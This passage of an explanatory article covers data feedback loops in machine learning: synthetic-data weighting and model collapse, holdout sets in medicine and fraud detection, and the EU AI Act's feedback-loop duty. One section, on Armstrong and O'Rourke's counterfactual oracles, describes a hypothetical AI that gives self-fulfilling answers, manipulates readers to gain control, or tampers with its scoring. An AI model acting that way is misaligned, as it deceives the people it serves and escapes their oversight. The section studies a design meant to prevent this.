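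Developers can also keep all the real and generated data and train on it with equal weights. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared this with two alternatives on three tasks: fitting a normal distribution, estimating the shape of a distribution without assuming a formula, and fine-tuning a language model. Replacing the data with new output in every round led to collapse on all three. Accumulating the data kept the models stable, even though the share of real data shrank towards zero. When the data accumulated but each version trained on a fixed-size sample of it, performance declined slowly.

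The average again shows why accumulation is stable. Suppose one real batch is followed by generated batches of the same size. When the collection contains $t$ batches, the newest one makes up only $1/t$ of it, so its random error moves the average by only $1/t$ of that error. The squared errors add up to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

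or about 1.64 times the error of the original real data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to many other models but leaves the best weights to future work. Accumulation therefore prevents collapse, but in this example the generated data still do harm. With zero weight for them, the error would have stayed at 1.00 instead of rising to 1.64.

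### Regression with more coefficients than records

The golden-ratio result did not originally cover models with more parameters than training records, as large neural networks can have. Garg and colleagues (ICLR 2026) studied this case in linear regression, where infinitely many formulas then fit the training data perfectly. A common choice is the formula with the smallest coefficients. The weight affects that formula's long-run error only through the fraction derived above, so the best share for the real data is again 0.618.

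The best weighting is different for ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. The penalty makes predictions less sensitive to noise but pulls them towards zero. Data generated from those predictions are also pulled towards zero, and the next round of training adds to the pull. In the long run, the effect is the same as dividing the penalty by $w$, the real data's share of the weight, so giving real and generated data equal weight doubles the effective penalty. The best share for the real data therefore approaches 1 as the penalty grows. With a very small penalty it is close to 0.618, and with very noisy data it can be as low as 0.5.

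For ridge regression, Garg and colleagues found that the real data should get at least half the weight in every case with new real data where they derived this optimum. Each round in their setup has as many generated outcomes as real ones, so a generated record should not count for more than a real one. Giving the real data 27% of the total weight when there are ten generated records for each real one is consistent with this, because each generated record still counts for much less than a real one.

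### Errors that do not average out

The golden-ratio calculation assumes that the model's errors are random. Suppose instead that it always generates heights that are too large by an amount $b$. The estimate inherits part of this error in every round, and its long-run bias is

$$\frac{1-w}{w}\,b$$

At $w = 0.618$ the bias is $0.62b$, and at $w = 0.1$ it is $9b$. If $b$ is as large as the typical random error of one round's real data, the golden-ratio weight does no better than discarding the generated data. Giving the real data a weight of about 0.78 would reduce the squared error by 23%. But if each round has 100 times as many real and generated records and $b$ stays the same, the best weight is about 0.99, and mixing reduces the squared error by only 1%. Developers with plenty of new real data therefore have little to gain from generated data if its errors are systematic.

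Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion for regression. In their model, a fraction $p$ of the training records follows a slightly wrong rule. With $n$ records in total and $d$ inputs, the test error is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the outcomes and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the wrong rule's answers and the right ones. More data shrink the first term but not the second. Suppose there are 100 inputs, $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, and 10% of the records are generated. Going from 10,000 records to a million then reduces the error from 0.02 to about 0.01. With only real data, it would have fallen from 0.01 to 0.0001.

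According to the paper, even one generated record per thousand can stop a model from improving with more data, but this result describes the limit as the amount of data grows indefinitely. With the same numbers, the second term would be one millionth, and the two terms would not be equal until there were about 100 million records.

Weighting does not remove this obstacle. In the first version of their paper, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) calculated that the best weight for the generated data falls to zero as the dataset grows. In the final version, they instead examined a method that repeatedly replaces the generated outcomes with the latest model's predictions. This method restored the normal rate of improvement, but its results were consistently worse than those from the real data alone.

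### Random draws and best guesses

Whether a model's errors are systematic depends partly on how it chooses its output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine photographs of women in healthcare that don't show whether each is a doctor or a nurse. If two thirds of the training labels are "nurse", a model that always gives the most likely label will label all of them nurses, while one that draws labels at random in the right proportions will keep the split at two thirds. The golden-ratio derivation assumes random draws, but much software publishes only the most likely output.

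In their analysis, $m$ new human labels and $k$ new model labels join the accumulated data in each round, all with weight one. Suppose every newly trained model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most $\delta$. The total bias then never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If 80% of new labels come from the model, the limit is $5\delta$. By the same reasoning, giving each model label a weight of 0.25 would lower the limit to $2\delta$, and a weight of zero would lower it to $\delta$. No weight on the model's labels can remove the remaining $\delta$, because the model exaggerates even when it trains only on human labels.

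In the photographs of everyday activities that Taori and Hashimoto selected for one experiment, 70% of the labels were female, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. The feedback loop therefore added 5 to 7 percentage points to the initial exaggeration of 20 points. In a simpler test, where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by less than one point over 90 rounds, while overall accuracy improved.

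In another experiment, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences, and the number of quotation marks served as a rough measure of repetitive text. When the model drew its words partly at random, the average number rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable sentence, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Training the model five times as long, so that it largely memorized its data, reduced the final figure from 5.7 to 0.8. But its perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, which means it became far worse at predicting human writing.

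### Unknown origins and proportions

To use any of these weights, developers must know which records the model generated. He, Xu and Cheng call this requirement a key limitation, especially for text from the web. In their simplest case, occasional mistakes do only moderate damage. If a fifth of the supposedly real records are in fact the previous model's output, the long-run error under the golden-ratio weight rises from 0.62 to 0.71. Mistakes concentrated on one kind of text, as detectors' mistakes often are, could do more harm.

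Developers also have to know the ratio of generated to real data. Suppose they believe there are ten generated records for each real one and give the real data 27% of the weight, but the amounts are actually equal. The long-run error is then 1.30, which is worse than if they had discarded the generated data. Giving the real data too much weight is safer, because the error can't rise above 1.00.

The derivation also assumes that the real world stays the same from round to round. If a language is changing, generated text passes on information that is partly out of date, so it should get less weight than the formula gives it.

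### Tests on language models

Most experiments with language models vary the amount of generated text rather than its weight. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories, with between 0.1% and 100% of the text coming from an earlier model. Even moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from additional training data. The researchers expected performance to plateau eventually, as in their theory, but the experiment does not establish that it does. The stories used as real data were also machine-made, by a larger model, Mixtral.

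Much larger experiments suggest that some generated text can help. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used the Mistral model to rephrase web pages and to write new textbook-style chapters. With a lot of training data, models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy on human-written text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased pages alone gave no such speedup, and the best share of rephrased pages settled at around 30%.

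The textbook-style text was less useful, and on its own it gave clearly worse results than web text. A mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but a mixture with two thirds did not. Rephrased pages may have been more useful because they still contain what their human authors wrote, while a chapter generated from a few keywords depends much more on what the model has already learned.

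These results don't show what happens in a feedback loop, because Kang and colleagues trained each model only once, on another model's output. None of these experiments tested the golden-ratio weight on a language model over repeated rounds. Drayson and colleagues came closer by retraining a model for nine rounds, but they based their weights on a detector's estimates.

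## Keeping some data free of the system's influence

The main alternative to estimating a weight is a *holdout*, a set of cases kept free of the system's influence. Its records need no discount, so the operator can train on them at a weight of one.

A hospital creates a holdout against an outcome effect by withholding the prediction for some patients and treating them as it would without the model. To guard against a selection effect, the operator has to look at some cases regardless of what the system recommends. A bank can lend to a few applicants without scoring them, and a police department can send some patrols to randomly chosen districts. Leaving a district without patrols would not work, because nobody would discover crime there. Developers can guard against copied output by paying people to translate without using the system.

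Cases should be held out at random. If doctors pick which patients go without a score, they will probably pick the ones who worry them least, and the baseline rate will look too low. A random holdout measures the baseline rate directly, which small random changes to live predictions cannot do.

### How many cases a holdout needs

To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $e$ at 95% confidence, the holdout needs about

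$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

cases. For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this is $3.84 \times 0.0475 / 0.0001$, or about 1,825. Only about 91 of those cases would have the outcome. Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many cases, about 7,300.

The number grows quickly when the operator needs a separate rate for each of many groups. The table assumes a rate of about 5% in every group and a margin of one percentage point.

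| What the holdout has to estimate | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One overall rate | 1,825 |
| Rates for 20 groups, with equal numbers from each | 36,500 |
| The same, with a 95% chance that all 20 estimates are within the margin | about 87,000 |
| The rate in a group that makes up 2% of the population, sampling everyone at the same rate | about 91,000 |

The figure in the third row is larger than the one in the second because, at 95% confidence for each group, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 estimates is off by more than the margin of error. The last row shows why an operator should sample small groups at a higher rate.

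A prediction model usually needs fewer cases than this, because it doesn't estimate every group separately. For example, it might assume that age affects risk the same way in every region. The number of cases needed then depends on how fast the model improves with more data.

### Sizing a holdout for a clinical risk score

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, treat the size as a trade-off. Patients in the holdout go without a score that might have helped them, but their records make the next score more accurate for everyone else. If $n$ of $N$ patients are in the holdout, the total cost is

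$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

Here $k_1$ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on $n$ records. The cost can be anything the hospital wants to reduce, such as the number of people who fall ill.

Suppose extra data reduce the second cost towards a floor $c$, so that $k_2(n) = c + a/n$ for some constant $a$. Apart from terms that don't depend on $n$, the total is then $(k_1-c)\,n + aN/n$, which is smallest at

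$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{aN}{k_1-c}}$$

The best holdout size therefore grows with the square root of the population. If a holdout of 10,000 patients is best for a population of 400,000, a population of 1.6 million needs 20,000, which is half the share. A hospital with 4,000 patients would need 1,000, or a quarter of them.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked through an example with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks too, so doctors give it only to women who seem likely to need it, and a score called ASPRE helps identify them. Doctors would treat women in the holdout according to ordinary guidelines. The example assumes 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, so $N$ is 400,000. It also assumes that the 10% of women with the highest predicted risk get aspirin.

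One method gave a best holdout size of 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years. A second method, which assumes less about how accuracy improves with data, gave 13,313 women and 8,164 expected cases. The sizes differ by about 3,000 women but the expected cases by only eight, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because a holdout that is too small can make the score inaccurate for everyone.

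A hospital should not copy these numbers. The researchers did not have the original ASPRE data, so they estimated the improvement from synthetic records. The paper also describes aspirin as reducing the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but its formulas use 37%. It gives two values for the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.35% and 2.2%. The higher value comes from a formula that uses a study in which the condition was more common than in the data behind the score. This difference would exaggerate the score's benefit and make the recommended holdout too small.

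Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout, because doctors' reasons for not treating them are often related to their risk. Suppose 100 patients have a high score, and doctors treat the 80 who also look unwell. The other 20 will probably do better than the 80 would have done untreated, so a model trained on the 20 would underestimate the risk.

A holdout can also fail if doctors learn from the score which signs to look for and apply that knowledge to patients without a score. A hospital can reduce this problem by having separate doctors treat the holdout patients. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. With 100 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the number of cases needed rises from 1,825 to about 5,400.

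Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compared holdouts with never updating the score and with retraining it on patients it has already influenced. They proved that if the true risks keep changing, the total loss from errors under either alternative grows at least in proportion to the population. With a holdout and more frequent updates, the loss can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the population size, so a population 1,000 times as large can have 100 times the loss. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that a score's usefulness depends directly on its accuracy.

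### Letting some suspicious payments through

Fraud detection has a strong selection effect because nobody finds out whether cardholders would have disputed the payments that software blocks. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes how the payments company Stripe dealt with this. In his example, the company blocks payments with a fraud score above 50, and a model retrained a year later does much worse. He attributes most of the decline to the blocking, which had removed the outcomes of the most suspicious payments from the training data, although criminals also change their methods.

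Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. Each of these got a weight of 20 in training, because it stood for 20 such payments. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, the threshold for blocking. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 are fraudulent, so there are probably about 80,000 fraudulent payments above the threshold. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below it. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%.

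In this example, Stripe accepts 4,000 frauds to learn that about 80% of the suspicious payments are fraudulent, with a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points. Letting through 1% of the suspicious payments instead would reduce the number of frauds to 800 but widen the margin to 2.5 points.

A later version spends less money on these exceptions by varying the chance of letting a payment through according to its score. The chance is highest just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and falls to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100. Stripe logs this chance, the original decision and the actual decision, so it can use inverse-probability weights without estimating the chance afterwards. The random exceptions supply the overlap that a fixed threshold lacks. But a single legitimate payment with a score of 100 can count as 10,000 payments, so the estimates for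 the highest scores are very uncertain.

### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, applied a similar idea to hypothetical AI systems far more capable than people. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that can only answer questions. If its reward depends on how accurate its answers turn out to be, it has an incentive to give answers that make themselves come true, or even to manipulate its readers into giving it more control. Their *counterfactual oracle* is meant to remove that incentive:

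1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. This is an *erasure*.
3. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

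If $o$ is the answer and $F$ is the outcome, one suitable reward is

$$R = -I_E\,(F-o)^2$$

where $I_E$ is one after an erasure and zero otherwise. $I_E$ acts as a weight, so every outcome that an answer could have influenced gets a weight of zero. The answer with the highest expected reward is the average outcome in cases where nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when people read it and can't influence them when they don't. This reasoning assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automated scoring.

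*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* notes that an erasure just means that the case has been selected for training. The random draw should happen after the system answers, so that the system can't behave differently on training cases. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* makes the same point about AI systems more generally.

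One drawback is that the answers predict what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of its original value plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. For a company that would make 6 without a prediction, the network learns to answer 6, but if the prediction is published, the company makes $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could settle on 10.5, which would come true because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

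The hidden-answer forecast is useful only for some questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want warnings that prevent the harm, so they need to know what would happen without the warning. But a driver who asks how long a route will take wants a travel time that accounts for other drivers seeing the forecast, which a counterfactual oracle would not provide.

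The other drawback is that the oracle learns slowly. If 1% of answers are hidden, collecting 1,825 outcomes takes about 182,500 questions. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases, the oracle gets one example of it per 100,000 questions on average. Hiding more answers speeds up learning, but people lose more answers, including warnings they may have badly needed. Each question also needs an outcome that someone will observe. For the oracle to learn whether a treatment works, somebody has to try it even when the answer is hidden.

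Other oracles can undermine the design. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the second answer could influence the outcome that determines the first oracle's reward. If two organizations each hide 1% of answers independently, both answers are hidden only about once in 10,000 questions, so they would have to coordinate which answers they hide. In the variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, answers are erased only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning. People then lose no answers, but the forecasts depend on how well that model describes a world without the answers.

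### Checking a weighting scheme against a holdout

A holdout that is too small for training can still show whether a set of weights works. The operator uses the weights to estimate the baseline rate from the influenced records and compares it with the rate in the holdout. If the two estimates have standard errors $s_w$ and $s_h$, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{s_w^2+s_h^2}$$

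and a gap of more than about twice this is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison has to cover subgroups as well as the total. In the earlier example of the shop that recommends kettles, a single average weight gave a baseline rate of 2% for both regular and new customers. Suppose the shop now shows no recommendation to 2,000 customers of each kind.

| Customers | Weighted estimate | Purchases in the holdout | Rate in the holdout (95% interval) |
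|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0% | 80 of 4,000 | 2.0% (1.6% to 2.5%) |
| Regular | 2.0% | 72 of 2,000 | 3.6% (2.9% to 4.5%) |
| New | 2.0% | 8 of 2,000 | 0.4% (0.2% to 0.8%) |

The total agrees perfectly, although both group estimates are badly wrong.

The operator should repeat the comparison after each retraining, with a new holdout each time because the baseline rate may change. Repeating it also helps separate real errors from chance. With 20 subgroups, about one will show a significant gap in each round even if the weights are perfect, but usually a different one each time. Combining the holdouts also makes smaller errors detectable. At a 5% rate, a holdout of 1,825 cases has a margin of about one percentage point, so it would often miss a gap of half a point, but four such holdouts together have a margin of half a point.

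The pattern of disagreement suggests where to look for the cause.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A steady gap in one subgroup | The system affects that group differently, or people record its outcomes differently |
| A gap that grows with each retraining | The weights leave part of the feedback loop in place |
| A gap mainly among records with large weights | The exposure probabilities are wrong, overlap is weak or a cap is too low |
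| Too few events in the weighted estimate where people act on warnings | The system prevents events, and the weights correct only for exposure |
| A sudden gap in many groups | Something else changed, such as the way staff record outcomes |

A gap can also mean that the system has influenced the holdout. Customers in the holdout may hear about a recommendation from friends, and patrols in one district may push crime into another. A police department also cannot use residents' reports as a ready-made holdout, because people in different districts report crime at different rates.

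Agreement with the holdout is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose the true rate is 5% and the weighted estimate is 6%. Even if that estimate had no random error, a holdout of 1,825 cases would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,700 cases. If the operator keeps adjusting the weights until the estimate matches the holdout, the match is no longer good evidence, so the operator should leave part of the holdout unused until the final check.

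Lenders have used such data to test other corrections. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 1,967 customers to whom the German lender Kreditech gave small loans without scoring them. These customers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of those Kreditech had accepted in the usual way, so a model tested only on records of the second group would have seemed much safer than it was.

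*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) used data from a randomized trial to test methods for correcting credit scores. One method was to select some rejected applicants, estimate how they would have repaid, and add those estimates to the training data. This improved the scores only modestly, while correcting how lenders evaluate their models was much more promising. A lender with a small holdout may therefore gain more by using it to choose between models than by adding it to the training data.

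### The ethics of withholding help

A holdout may deprive people of help that the operator believes is useful. By the figures in the pre-eclampsia example, the 10,271 women in the holdout would have about 17 to 32 more cases than if they had received the score, depending on which of the two printed rates is right.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without a holdout is often less ethical than having one, because the score then becomes inaccurate for the whole population. Their argument depends on weighing harm to the women in the holdout against the benefit to women who become pregnant later. Someone who thinks doctors owe each patient the best available care can accept all the calculations and still object. The formula can represent that view only by making $k_1$ infinite, which rules out a holdout. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that people in such settings have to make do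 with a less accurate score. They consider holdouts easier to justify for less serious conditions that doctors already identify well without a score, such as tooth decay.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines the question through medical and research ethics. It covers the duties to help patients, avoid harming them, respect their choices and treat them fairly, as well as informed consent, honesty and clinical equipoise. Equipoise means real uncertainty among experts about which of two treatments is better, and it is easiest to claim when a score is new. Withholding a score is harder to defend once trials have shown that it improves care, but a useful score also changes outcomes and so distorts its own training data.

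A hospital can reduce the harm by giving holdout patients the usual care and not putting anyone in the holdout twice. It can also wait to calculate their scores until the outcomes are known, so that staff never withhold a warning they already have. If it introduces a score gradually, it can randomize the order in which clinics receive it and use the waiting clinics as a temporary holdout. Excluding the patients who seem to be at highest risk protects them, but it leaves no uninfluenced data about the people for whom an accurate score matters most. A compromise is to give them a smaller chance of being in the holdout, as Stripe does with its most suspicious payments.

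In lending and policing, a holdout can harm the people in it. A borrower who gets a loan without a credit check may end up with a debt they cannot repay, and a random patrol may stop people whom officers had no reason to suspect.

### The feedback-loop duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they have gone on sale or into use. According to the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and address any feedback loops that do arise with "appropriate mitigation measures".

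The Act does not prescribe weights, holdouts or a permitted amount of bias. A system that updates itself after every case clearly continues to learn, but the article does not specify whether the duty also covers systems that stay fixed until their operators train a new version, as many in the earlier examples do.

The duty was originally due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

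- From **2 December 2027**, it applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud.
- From **2 August 2028**, it applies to systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws in Annex I.

Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But if a high-risk system is intended for public authorities, its providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

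Technical standards may eventually make the duty more specific, because the Act presumes that systems meeting the official standards comply with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to check weights by subgroup. A new Article 4a allows organizations, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. For organizations other than the providers of high-risk systems, the article specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. These organizations may use sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. The article does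 not require them to look for such bias.
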